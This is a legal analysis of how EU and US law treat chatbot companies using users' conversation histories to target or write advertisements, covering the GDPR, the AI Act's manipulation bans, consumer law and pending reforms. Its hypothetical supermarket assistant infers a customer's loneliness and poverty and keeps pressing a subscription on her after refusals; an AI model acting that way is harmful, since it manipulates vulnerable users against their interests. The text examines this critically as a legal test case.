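According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Facebook's revised privacy policy lets it collect people's prompts, the assistant's responses, the actions they request and their feedback. It also collects what other people tell the assistant about them. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) notes that Meta can also use information from across its products to personalise features, content and ads inside the assistant. Someone's activity on Instagram could therefore influence what the assistant tells them.

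An assistant with a stored memory, such as ChatGPT, can have a similar effect without any advertisement. If a man mentions a knee injury in March and asks about hiking boots in June, the assistant may recommend a cushioned pair and explain why they suit his knee. Meta announced that it would use conversations to choose what people see elsewhere, whereas a stored memory can shape the wording of the advice itself.

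### Why the GDPR covers writing as well as choosing

Article 4 of the GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, including storing, consulting and using it. The definition applies regardless of what the company produces with the data.

Suppose a man in Austria tells an assistant over several weeks that he is training for a mountain hike, that his knee hurts on the way down and that he is short of money after a divorce. An advertising system could use this to pick him out of a million users for a boot advertisement. It could also show the advertisement to all of them but have a model write his version around steep descents and low prices. Or the assistant could recommend the boots in an answer that nobody has paid for.

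Advertising law clearly covers selecting a user to see an ad. Whether it covers wording tailored to that user is disputed, and it generally does not cover an answer that no advertiser paid for. The GDPR covers all three, because each uses what the user said in the chat. It applies equally to search engines, chatbots and social networks, so ChatGPT's classification does not matter here.

The GDPR mostly sets conditions on using chat history for persuasion rather than banning it. A company needs one of six legal grounds. It must also collect data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The man mentioned his knee to get a training plan, so using it to sell him boots needs its own justification. If a model writes a persuasive text without using anyone's personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the writing.

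### Which legal grounds are available

Companies have mainly relied on three legal grounds for processing personal data to personalise advertising: the processing is necessary for a contract with the user, it serves a "legitimate interest" that the user's rights do not override, or the user has consented. The EU's Court of Justice examined all three in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21, 2023). The case arose after the German competition authority forbade Meta to combine Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps unless users consented.

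The Court held that processing is necessary for a contract only if the company could not provide the main service without it. Personalisation may be useful to the user without meeting that test. Advertising can be a legitimate interest, but the Court found that users' rights outweighed Meta's interest because users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the company to personalise advertisements with their data unless they consent.

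This left consent. The Court accepted that people can validly consent even when the company is dominant. But they must be free to refuse processing that the service does not need and still use the service, for an appropriate fee if necessary.

The same reasoning should apply to chat histories, even though a chatbot company might argue that users expect its assistant to remember them because they can see it doing so. A user who expects the assistant to remember his knee problem when it plans his training does not necessarily expect it to use that information to promote a manufacturer's boots.

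Consent must also be specific and informed. If a screen asks only whether the company may show more relevant ads, the man would expect the company to choose ads for him, not to have a model write one based on his knee and his budget. The company could argue that one consent is enough because choosing and writing ads serve the same purpose, advertising. One consent may be enough, but it can hardly be informed if the screen leaves out one of the practices, so a careful company would describe both.

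Even valid consent does not let a company use everything it has learned about a person. In *Schrems v Meta* (case C-446/21, 2024), the Court held that a social network may not target advertising using all the personal data it has obtained, with no time limit and no distinction between types of data. The Court did not specify an acceptable period. An assistant that kept every conversation for years and made them all available for writing advertisements would be hard to reconcile with that judgment.

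### Sensitive facts that the user never stated

A user's remark about his knee pain is health data. The GDPR prohibits using such special-category data unless an exception applies, and the realistic exception for advertising is explicit consent. Most chat histories also contain remarks that reveal sensitive information only indirectly, and the EU Court of Justice has interpreted the prohibition broadly enough to cover many of them.

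In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (case C-184/20, 2022), a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, which the authorities published online. The declaration included the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name was processing special-category data, because readers could infer the person's sexual orientation from it.

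The 2023 judgment against Meta applied similar reasoning to visits to websites and apps. If the data can reveal sensitive information, it does not matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. Draft guidelines by the EDPB (2025), the board of EU data-protection authorities, give the example of a company that infers people's religion from visits to places of worship or purchases of particular foods.

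Meta's exclusion of sensitive topics may not cover hints about a person's religion in conversations about something else. Someone planning a hike might ask in one conversation for quiet places to pray along the route, and in another for trail food without pork. If software used these requests to choose or write a food advertisement, it could be relying on the person's religion even if it treated both conversations as being about hiking.

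The Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item. Months of chat transcripts will usually contain at least one. To use the transcripts for advertising, a company would therefore need explicit consent or software that reliably removes the sensitive parts first.

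The trade association IAB Europe (2025) wants a narrower rule, under which data count as special-category only if the company intends to infer something sensitive and does so. It argues that a very broad rule complicates legitimate work such as brand safety (keeping advertisements away from unsuitable content). The concern is reasonable, since almost any long chat history could reveal something sensitive. But the Court has held that the company's aim is irrelevant, and data-protection authorities cannot overrule the Court through guidelines.

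The exception for data that people have manifestly made public is of little use to chatbot companies, because a remark to an assistant is not public. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner behind the 2024 case, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, but the Court held that even this did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation, from outside websites and apps, for advertising.

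The GDPR's explicit consent requirement matters more for ChatGPT than for social networks, because the DSA's ban on advertising based on sensitive data probably does not apply to most of ChatGPT.

### The right to object to direct marketing

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including any profiling connected with it. They don't have to give a reason, and the company cannot refuse on the ground that its own interests outweigh theirs. If the company relies on their consent to use the data, withdrawing that consent has much the same effect.

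The EDPB's draft treats showing someone a targeted online advertisement as direct marketing, and describes it as presenting a commercial message "directly and individually to an end user". The draft cites a judgment in which the Court said it makes no difference whether the company picks the recipient in advance or sends the advertisement to many people at random. An individually generated message fits the draft's description very well, even if everyone else also receives one of their own.

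If the man in Austria objects, the company has to stop using his chat history to choose or write his advertisements. It could still show him the same boot advertisement it shows everyone else, and the assistant could still use the information about his knee to plan his training. A recommendation of boots would probably not be direct marketing if nobody paid for it, but it might be if the company earned a commission on the sale.

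The draft less clearly covers political messages, because it refers to a commercial purpose. Even if it doesn't cover them, a party needs explicit consent to use personal data to target online advertisements, and voters can withdraw that consent.

### Whether persuasion "significantly affects" someone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect a person. Refusing someone a loan or a job is the usual example. If an advertisement counted as such a decision, the company would in practice need the person's explicit consent. It would also have to explain the logic involved and let the person contest the decision before a human.

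Under the authorities' 2018 guidelines on Article 22, the test is whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. An ordinary fashion advertisement based on age, sex and region is too trivial under the guidelines. Repeatedly showing advertisements for expensive loans to someone in financial difficulty is different, because the person may end up deeper in debt.

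The EDPB's 2025 draft lists factors that point towards a significant effect. They include how intrusive the profiling is, whether the company tracks people across websites and devices, what people expect, how the advertisement reaches them, and whether the company uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities.

The EDPB (2026) received 33 responses to its consultation on the draft. Eighteen came from companies and business associations, which concentrated on Article 22, advertising restrictions and age checks. IAB Europe asked the authorities to state that personalised advertising is not in itself a decision under Article 22, arguing that it differs fundamentally from credit scoring or hiring. The EDPB's final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) says in its summary that showing someone particular content through a recommendation system may be such a decision,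 notably when the consequences can be serious.

For most advertising, the experiments on persuasion support the industry's position. Personal data added less than half a point, on average, to a model's effect on political opinions, and an advertisement for boots rarely has a serious effect on anyone. But Article 22 concerns the effect on one person, which an average can hide, and it does not require that effect to come from the personal data. In the book-shopping experiment, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. A book costs little, but a similar shift towards a high-interest loan could do lasting damage to someone who has just told the assistant about a divorce and unpaid bills.

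It is also unclear what the "decision" would be. The Court interprets the word broadly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) it held that producing a credit score can be a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A lawyer could argue that software also makes a decision when it picks the argument most likely to work on a particular person. The right to contest that decision would be of little use after the person has read the advertisement, but the duty to explain the logic would be valuable, because the man could learn that the system had used his money worries to decide what to tell him. The DSA's explanation of why he received the advertisement might leave that out.

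Article 22 probably covers persuasion only in unusual cases, where the stakes are high and the system exploits information it has about the person. A broader interpretation would require the same procedure for ordinary advertisements, such as those for shoes, as for loan refusals.

### Where the protection is weak

A person can give up much of this protection with one click. The German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) argues in *Perspectives for the Regulation of Personalised Advertising* (2025) that people cannot realistically understand what they are agreeing to, that many consent screens push them towards "yes", and that the number of requests wears them out. A chatbot company could ask for consent once, on the first day, before the user knows what they will later tell the chatbot.

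The GDPR is also hard to apply to a message that uses only what the person has just typed. If the man asks which boots are best for a bad knee, the assistant has to use that sentence to answer him. If a boot manufacturer is paying for a recommendation, the model also uses it, in the same step, to sell. Under the Court's test for contracts, using the sentence to sell should need its own legal ground, since the assistant could answer without doing so. But nobody could easily separate the part of the reply that answers the question from the part the manufacturer is paying for. OpenAI runs advertisements on a separate system, which makes the division much clearer.

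GDPR rights also belong to individuals, so the man can ask what the company knows about him but not what it told his neighbour. He would not find out if a model had offered wealthier hikers a longer guarantee, and the GDPR does not require a public archive that a researcher could search.

Enforcement is slow. The German authority issued its order against Meta in February 2019, and the Court of Justice did not give its judgment until July 2023. Clubic's *EDRi* reports that the privacy organisation noyb fought the Irish data-protection authority for ten years before Meta was fined €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring data to the United States. A company can replace its assistant several times in ten years. Agence Europe's *EU Council formalises streamlining of GDPR rules for data transfers between countries* (2025) reports that the member states approved new rules in November 2025 to speed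 up cross-border complaints.

### The proposal to ban profiling for advertising

vzbv wants the EU to prohibit tracking and profiling for advertising because it regards consent as inadequate. Companies could no longer follow people across websites, combine their own data with outside data, or use sensitive data. New rules would also limit how far they could infer further characteristics from the data they hold. Every company that processes personal data for personalised advertising would have to join a European register.

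Under this proposal, automated advertising auctions would continue, but they would use information about the web page, the device and the advertiser's own customers instead of detailed profiles. vzbv argues that the industry would lose less than it claims, citing a 2019 American study in which tracking raised the revenue of journalistic websites by only 4%, and a 2020 British audit which found that only about half of what advertisers spent reached the publishers.

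The proposal was written for an industry in which hundreds of companies trade data, so it fits chat history imperfectly. A chatbot company does not need to track people across the web, because its users tell it about themselves. A ban on tracking and merging data would therefore not affect its main source of data. The limits on inference would matter more. A company could perhaps still use the fact that the man had asked about boots, but not infer from his divorce that he was likely to respond to a discount. A full ban on profiling for advertising would presumably also stop a model from writing advertisements based on his history. Advertisements matched to the current conversation might still be allowed as contextual advertising, and that conversation could contain enough information for a chatbot to target them effectively.

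The industry's general defence, as vzbv describes it, is that personalised advertising pays for free services. In its October 2025 response to the EDPB, IAB Europe asked the authorities to interpret the existing limits more narrowly and to leave interpretation of the DSA to other regulators. The consumer organisations have the better argument about consent, because it requires people to judge uses they cannot foresee. Their evidence on revenue is weaker, because the 4% figure concerns tracking on news sites before language models and is a poor guide to what a chat history is worth.

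*Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026), written for the European Commission, also finds gaps in the law. It concludes that much of the market's innovation conflicts with the aims of EU law on privacy, safety and fairness, and that growing use of AI could make this worse.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU's current negotiations are moving in another direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It includes the disputed change to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The member states, meeting in the Council, agreed their position on the whole package in October 2026. Three other changes are also relevant to chat histories:

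| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for AI | New article on legitimate interest in developing and operating AI | Keeps a shorter version of the article |
| Sensitive data in AI | New exception to the prohibition | Keeps the exception, with more safeguards |
| Tracking preferences | Websites must respect a choice that people make once, for example in their browser | Drops this |

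The article on legitimate interest could matter most. It covers the operation of AI systems as well as their training, and European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* explains that "operation" includes users' prompts and other interactions. The Paypers reports Schrems's view that personalised advertising that is now unlawful without consent could become lawful if a company uses AI to do it.

That could happen, but the wording does not clearly provide for it. The article refers to the existing legal ground, under which a company must still show that the processing is necessary and that users' rights do not outweigh its interest. Meta failed to show the latter in 2023, although the Court accepted that advertising can be a legitimate interest. Declaring the operation of AI legitimate would therefore not by itself reverse the judgment. European Law Blog raises a subtler concern that authorities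 and courts may examine the remaining conditions less strictly once the legislature has approved the interest. Users would keep the right to object to direct marketing in any case.

In the draft of 2 October, a recital excludes data that someone provides to an AI system while using it from the exception for sensitive data. Using what the man types about his knee would still require another exception, such as explicit consent. The article on legitimate interest has no comparable limit, so his remarks about boots and money would have less protection.

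A chatbot company can usually identify people through their accounts, so the dispute over the definition of personal data matters less for it. The dispute could matter if the company passed an advertiser a summary such as "hiker, sore knee, small budget" under a code number. An advertiser that could not identify the person might argue that the summary was not personal data in its hands, and then have its own model write the message.

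None of this is law yet. The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027 and can only then start negotiating with the Council, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, but The Paypers lists Germany as a supporter. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the federation vzbv asked legislators to delete the exception for sensitive data and to allow personal data in AI development only under strict conditions. It also repeated its view that banning tracking and profiling for advertising would work better than adjusting the consent rules.

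## Bans on manipulation and unfair commercial practices

The GDPR limits what a company may do with facts about a person. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), or AI Act, and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive contain bans that depend on how a message affects the person who reads it. A company cannot escape these bans by sending everyone the same message.

In a hypothetical case, a woman uses a supermarket's shopping assistant to order meals for one. She asks for the cheapest brands and once mentions that nobody has visited since she moved. The assistant infers that she is lonely and short of money. It offers her a dinner club with recipes and an online chat group, for €24 a month with a minimum term of one year, and writes, "You've eaten alone every night this week. On Thursdays you wouldn't have to." She says no twice, and each time the assistant tries again the next evening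 in different words. On the third evening she signs up, committing herself to pay €288.

### Two bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two of its bans concern persuasion. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes them as complementary because one covers covert influence and the other covers the exploitation of vulnerable people.

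| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | Has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | The same |
| Decision | Appreciably impairs an informed decision, so that the person decides differently | No separate requirement |
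| Harm | Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The same |

The assistant's technique may well be manipulative under the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5, published in February 2025. They give the example of a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data and thereby causes significant harm. Nobody at the supermarket needs to have planned this, because according to the guidelines a system can learn manipulative techniques in training. The technique is not subliminal, because the guidelines use that word for stimuli too brief or subtle to notice, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains.

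The supermarket would reply that it was only personalising its advertising. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that, under the guidelines, using AI to fit advertising to people's preferences is not inherently manipulative if it complies with Article 5 and with data-protection, consumer and platform law. This is partly circular, since compliance with Article 5 is what is in dispute, but it does mean that personalisation alone does not breach the article. Loneliness is hardly a preference, however, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* lists predicting emotional responses and customising messages among the marketing techniques that need careful evaluation.

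Article 5(1)(b) fits this woman's case badly, though it seems to cover it. The guidelines exclude loneliness from "specific social or economic situation" because anyone can experience it, and leave its exploitation to Article 5(1)(a). Being short of money may count, since the guidelines mention over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment, but a taste for cheap brands proves neither. The sales pitch also played on her loneliness more than on her poverty.

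Under Article 5(1)(a), her two refusals are useful evidence that the assistant changed her decision, but they do not prove that it impaired her judgement, since a good argument can also change someone's mind.

The harm requirement is the most serious obstacle. The guidelines count financial and psychological harm, and they consider its severity, duration and reversibility and the person's vulnerability. A debt of €288 could make this woman fall behind on her rent, though it would only annoy most customers. In the guidelines' example of financial exploitation, which is much more drastic, software aims advertisements for predatory financial products at desperate people in poor districts. A court would find significant harm more easily if the assistant had pressed a high-interest loan on her. Selling most ordinary goods will not cause significant harm, whatever methods the assistant uses.

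Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has also required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The woman would learn that no human was writing to her, but not that the assistant had inferred she was lonely. A separate duty to inform people about emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it would not apply to this assistant, which had only her orders and what she typed.

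### The same messages under consumer law

Article 5 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits a commercial practice that falls short of "professional diligence" and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect of a trader acting honestly and in good faith. Material distortion means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The AI Act describes distortion in almost the same words but also requires significant harm, so a practice can be unfair under the directive without being prohibited by the AI Act.

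EU law on unfair commercial practices can apply to a message sent to only one person. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's false statement to a single customer was a commercial practice.

It is less certain that the supermarket failed in its professional diligence. Selling company to lonely people is an ordinary business, and dating sites do it openly. The objection here is that the supermarket worked out a customer's weakness from her groceries and kept appealing to it. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), an academic project on platform regulation, proposes stating explicitly that exploiting "digital vulnerability" breaches professional diligence. The current directive leaves the courts to decide this.

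The rules on aggressive practices, in Articles 8 and 9, look more promising. They prohibit harassment, coercion and undue influence that significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means using a position of power to apply pressure. In *Orange Polska* (2019) the Court described it as the forced conditioning of the consumer's will. One warm sentence from an assistant does not meet that description, but three evenings of such sentences might if the assistant knows how the consumer lives and she uses it to buy her food.

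Under Article 9, courts must also consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune or circumstance so grave that it impaired the consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement would qualify more easily than a month of loneliness after moving to a new town. The trader must have been aware of the circumstance, and the supermarket could argue that it was not, because no employee had read the conversation. That defence deserves little sympathy, since the company chose to let software read the conversation and act on it, but no court appears to have rejected the defence yet.

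The simplest argument may rest on the blacklist in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, email or "other remote media". Two more attempts after a person has refused twice could meet that description, and nobody would have to show that the person was lonely or what effect the messages had.

### The average reader of a message for one person

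Outside the blacklist, a court normally asks how the practice would affect the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca* (2024) that cognitive biases can impair this consumer's decisions. A judge can imagine the average customer reading a printed leaflet, but only one customer read these messages, and the assistant tailored them to how she differed from the others.

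A court that considered the supermarket's average customer would probably find the line about Thursdays harmless, and the supermarket would avoid liability because it had tailored the message so well. The directive partly prevents this by judging a practice directed at a particular group by its effect on the group's average member. It also protects groups that are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect. Loneliness is not on that list, but the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats the list as open. Foreseeability should be easy to show, because the assistant inferred the customer's loneliness before it wrote to her.

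Under the same guidance, the test for a highly personalised practice can take the perspective of the single person who was subject to it. This is the broadest reading the wording allows, since it leaves "average" with very little meaning, and the guidance does not bind courts.

If the law judged every message by its actual reader, an ordinary offer could become unfair because one customer was unusually gullible, and no shop could guard against that. A court could avoid this problem by considering only weaknesses that the system had inferred or the customer had mentioned. For example, a supermarket whose software had inferred that a customer was lonely would be liable for using her loneliness, but not for a trait that neither it nor its software had detected.

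### Is advertising in a chatbot manipulative by design?

The legal scholars Mooij and Puri (2025) focused on the chatbot itself in *From Large Language Models to Long Lasting Manipulations*, which they wrote before ChatGPT carried advertisements. In their example, a user distressed by a break-up asks for advice, and the chatbot replies by recommending self-care, with links to clothes and shoes.

They argue that people confide in a chatbot because its developers designed it to talk like a person. The company can then use earlier conversations to influence users without their noticing. On this view, one could say that advertising in a general-purpose chatbot always exploits its users and that Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits it.

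Mooij and Puri acknowledge the difficulty that some people use a chatbot only as a search engine, but the harm requirement is a stronger objection. Someone who asks for an apple pie recipe and sees a labelled card for a €12 baking tin suffers no significant harm, however much she trusts the chatbot. If trust alone made people vulnerable, the word would also no longer distinguish the woman in the dinner club from everyone else. The argument supports a new law more than it interprets this one.

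They also discuss a narrower idea, replacing the average consumer with the average prompt. The law would protect a question about getting over a break-up from commercial exploitation, but not one about apple pie. OpenAI's rule against cards beside conversations that reveal grief or loneliness works roughly this way. Mooij and Puri object that developers would decide what counts as vulnerable, and that their software would reproduce their biases. Another problem is that prompts may not look vulnerable individually. In the supermarket example, none of the woman's requests for cheap meals does, and the assistant got most of its information about her by combining them.

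Their last suggestion is to cap the personal data available for advertising, perhaps at ten data points. A fixed number would be clear, though authorities would have to inspect source code to enforce it. The cap would also do little to protect this woman, since the assistant needed only two facts to write its pitch.

### Proving that the message made the difference

Suppose the supermarket's assistant approaches 10,000 customers it classifies as lonely, wording the offer differently for each. 600 of them join the dinner club, including 400 who would have joined after a plain offer. The pressure therefore produced about 200 extra contracts, worth €57,600, but nobody can tell which 200 of the 600 they are. The chance that any one of the 600 joined because of the pressure is about one in three.

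Those odds would make it hard for a member to get her money back. An authority enforcing the directive has an easier task, because it needs to show only that the practice was *likely* to change decisions. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is worded more strictly, since it refers to "causing" a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken and uses "reasonably likely" only for the harm. But it also covers systems that merely have the objective of distorting behaviour, so it can hardly depend on a completed sale.

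The odds improve if the effect is strong enough. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that about 56% of the people who chose a sponsored book when using the persuasive chatbot would not have done so with the neutral one.

To show that the *loneliness* made the difference, the experiment would need a third group that received equally persistent messages with no mention of eating alone. The political experiments suggest that personal facts might add little. The cause of the effect hardly matters under the directive, because a court can judge the whole practice, including its persistence. A breach of Article 5(1)(b) is harder to prove, because the system must distort behaviour by exploiting the vulnerability.

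All of this depends on someone having the figures. The supermarket may have them, because companies often test different messages against each other, but an outsider does not. The woman saw a friendly offer and has no reason to think that her neighbour saw something else. If she complains, an investigator who types the same requests into the assistant may get a different reply. One unpleasant message in her transcript could be a chance output of the model, and showing a pattern takes many transcripts.

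### Political persuasion

If the assistant belonged to a political party and pressed the woman to vote for that party, the directive would not help her, because a vote is not a purchase. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, calls the directive a "safety net" for consumers where the AI Act and the DSA are limited in scope, but voters have no equivalent.

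Article 5 of the AI Act also applies outside commerce, so a political party's chatbot can in principle break it. But the ban requires harm, and the woman loses no money by voting differently and probably suffers no psychological harm. A lawyer could argue that manipulated elections harm a whole population, since Article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to groups. That case would be difficult to win because the guidelines usually deal with physical, psychological and economic harm. The chatbots in the British experiment were also most persuasive when they used facts and evidence, which a ban on manipulation is supposed to allow. If some of those facts are false, the technique may be deceptive, but that doesn't establish the harm the ban requires.

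The disclosure rules add little protection. Article 50 requires a label on some AI-written text about matters of public interest, but only when someone publishes it to inform the public. A private reply to one voter is not published in that sense. The voter is also entitled to know that she is talking to an AI, but a party's chatbot will usually make that obvious anyway.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

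The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the general clause and the rules on aggressive practices. Several of its changes would help the woman in the dinner club.

The new test for who counts as vulnerable covers disability, age and credulity, and also any misfortune or situation serious enough to cloud someone's judgement, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. The trade association techUK, in its own *The Digital Fairness Act*, finds the wording vague and notes that the Commission has not clarified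 its scope. Severe isolation might qualify, though ordinary loneliness might not be serious enough.

Article 10 would prohibit every trader from designing or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It does not require significant harm, and a breach would automatically be an unfair practice. The drafters mainly had in mind tricks such as pre-ticked boxes and false claims of scarcity. A chatbot's replies are arguably part of how a trader operates its interface. But the proposal's list of banned designs, as summarised in Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), does not include a sales pitch written around someone's private troubles.

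Article 12, on personalised advertising, would only extend the DSA's bans on profiling minors and on profiling with special-category data to all traders. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not. Loneliness and poverty are not special categories, so the dinner club falls outside the article.

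Article 13 of the proposal would prohibit harmful personalised prices where the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. It might therefore stop the supermarket from using the woman's desperation for company to charge her more, but no specific rule would stop the supermarket from using the same fact to write her advertisement.

The recitals are the most relevant part for chatbots. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026) reports that they extend the limits on personalised advertising to recommendations in natural-language systems, but are not legally binding. This would support applying the limits to how a message is written as well as who receives it, at least for minors and sensitive data. Article 17 would also let people switch off features that simulate a relationship in products that foreseeably encourage compulsive or excessive use. A supermarket's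 assistant may not be such a product, but an AI companion that sold subscriptions could be.

The proposal may help more with proof. Under Article 34, courts and authorities could order a company to disclose evidence of how an online practice is designed and what effect it has, subject to protection for trade secrets. An authority could use this to demand the supermarket's instructions to the model and its comparison of the 6% and 4% sign-up rates. The companion proposal on enforcement would let the Commission itself fine large companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but only for infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states.

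Critics disagree about what is wrong with the package. *Eine verpasste Chance* (Dachwitz, 2026), a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, calls it patchwork that leaves consumers exposed to online tracking and data trading. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, had argued in May that rules based on categories of vulnerability would conflict with existing safeguards in the GDPR and the DSA. That objection has some force for health data, which both laws protect, but much less for loneliness, which neither law specifically mentions.

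The Parliament and the Council had not adopted positions by early December 2026, and techUK expects many months of negotiation. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. Until then, the woman's best claim is under the 2005 directive.

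## United States law on targeted advertising and chatbots

The United States has no counterpart to the Digital Services Act or the Political Advertising Regulation, and Congress has never passed a general privacy law. The relevant US rules come from privacy statutes in about twenty states, a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and election law. The state statutes regulate "targeted advertising", but they define it so narrowly that a chatbot company can usually base ads on its own users' conversations without meeting the definition.

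### What the states call targeted advertising

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act took effect in 2023. Many later states followed its limited model instead of California's stronger one, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act* (2026). The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-575. Definitions* defines targeted advertising as displaying an advertisement selected "based on personal data obtained from that consumer's activities over time" and across unaffiliated websites or apps, to predict the person's preferences or interests. The code still contained this definition in October 2026.

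Whether an advertisement meets the legal definition of targeted advertising depends mainly on where the data came from. Virginia's law expressly excludes advertisements based on activity within a company's own websites or apps, on the context of a current search query or visit, or on a consumer's request for information or feedback.

Colorado's definition, in *Section 6-1-1303 Definitions* of the 2023 Colorado Revised Statutes, has the same exclusions but covers data "obtained or inferred over time", so it clearly covers a company that guesses someone's interests from visits to other companies' sites. It still doesn't cover inferences a company makes from activity on its own service.

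California uses the term "cross-context behavioral advertising", which covers targeting based on someone's activity across businesses, websites or apps other than the one "with which the consumer intentionally interacts" (quoted in National Law Review's *How do state privacy statutes differ in their definitions of targeted advertising*). California has no express exclusion for search queries, but according to National Law Review's *How do state statutes differ in terms of their targeted advertising exemptions*, an advertisement matched to a query may not meet the definition.

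Even when these definitions apply, advertisers have only a modest duty. Virginians can opt out of targeted advertising, whereas a political party in the EU must get a voter's consent before targeting her. In California, people can opt out of having a company share their personal information for cross-context advertising (AdExchanger, *What Does the CPRA Mean for Behavioral Advertising*).

### A chatbot that advertises from its own conversations

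Virginia's definition of targeted advertising excludes advertisements based on the context of a user's current query and those based on activity within the company's own app. ChatGPT's sponsored cards, which OpenAI matches to the conversation, mostly fall outside the definition for these reasons. For example, a woman in Virginia might tell a chatbot in September that she has taken up the cello, and in November that her neighbour complains about the noise. She asks how to practise quietly, and an advertisement for an electric cello with headphones appears below the answer. The definition excludes this advertisement whether the company matched it only to her question or also used the September conversation.

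The exclusions make sense for a music shop that recommends strings to someone who bought a cello there. They make less sense for a general chatbot, because its own conversations can reveal as much about a person as a data broker could piece together from many websites.

| What the chatbot company does | Virginia and Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Matches an advertisement to the woman's question | Not targeted advertising | Probably not cross-context advertising |
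| Picks one using three months of her chats | Not targeted advertising | Not cross-context advertising |
| Picks one using her visits to music shops' websites | Targeted advertising | Cross-context advertising |
| Advertises the same cello to everyone, but has a model write her version from those visits | Doubtful | Arguable |

If a model uses outside data only to write the advertisement, whether the Virginia and Colorado laws apply depends on the word "selected". The woman's visits affected how the model described the product but not which product she saw. A lawyer could argue that her version is a separate advertisement, as on the wide reading of the EU's political advertising rules, but the model composed that version and did not select it. California's definition refers to "targeting" and not to selection, which leaves more room to cover an advertisement's wording.

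An assistant that reads its user's email or browses shops for her is also hard to classify, because it collects data about her activity on other companies' services but does so through its own app.

### Stricter rules for sensitive data

State rules on sensitive data apply to more of what a chatbot does. Virginia requires consent before a company processes sensitive data, and processing includes any use, so the rule covers using the data to write an advertisement as well as to choose its audience.

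Virginia and Colorado define sensitive data more narrowly than the EU does, and neither includes political opinions. Virginia covers data revealing a health "diagnosis", while Colorado also covers a health "condition". A user who tells an assistant about a sore knee has given it health data under the GDPR, but in Virginia the remark might not count unless it revealed a diagnosis.

Virginia and Colorado also let people opt out of some profiling, but only when it is used for decisions such as whether someone gets a loan, housing, insurance or a job. Neither state lists persuasion among these decisions, so the argument over whether an advertisement "significantly affects" someone would hardly arise there.

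Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, defines targeted advertising much as Virginia's law does but is stricter about sensitive data. Even with consent, a company may collect or process such data only where strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested. A chatbot does not need to know about a user's illness to sell her something, even if it needs that information to answer her question.

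Maryland also prohibits targeted advertising to anyone the company knows, or should know, is under 18. In Virginia, a company needs a parent's consent to use data from a known child for targeted advertising, according to the Virginia Attorney General's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act Summary* (2026). Virginia defines a child as someone under 13.

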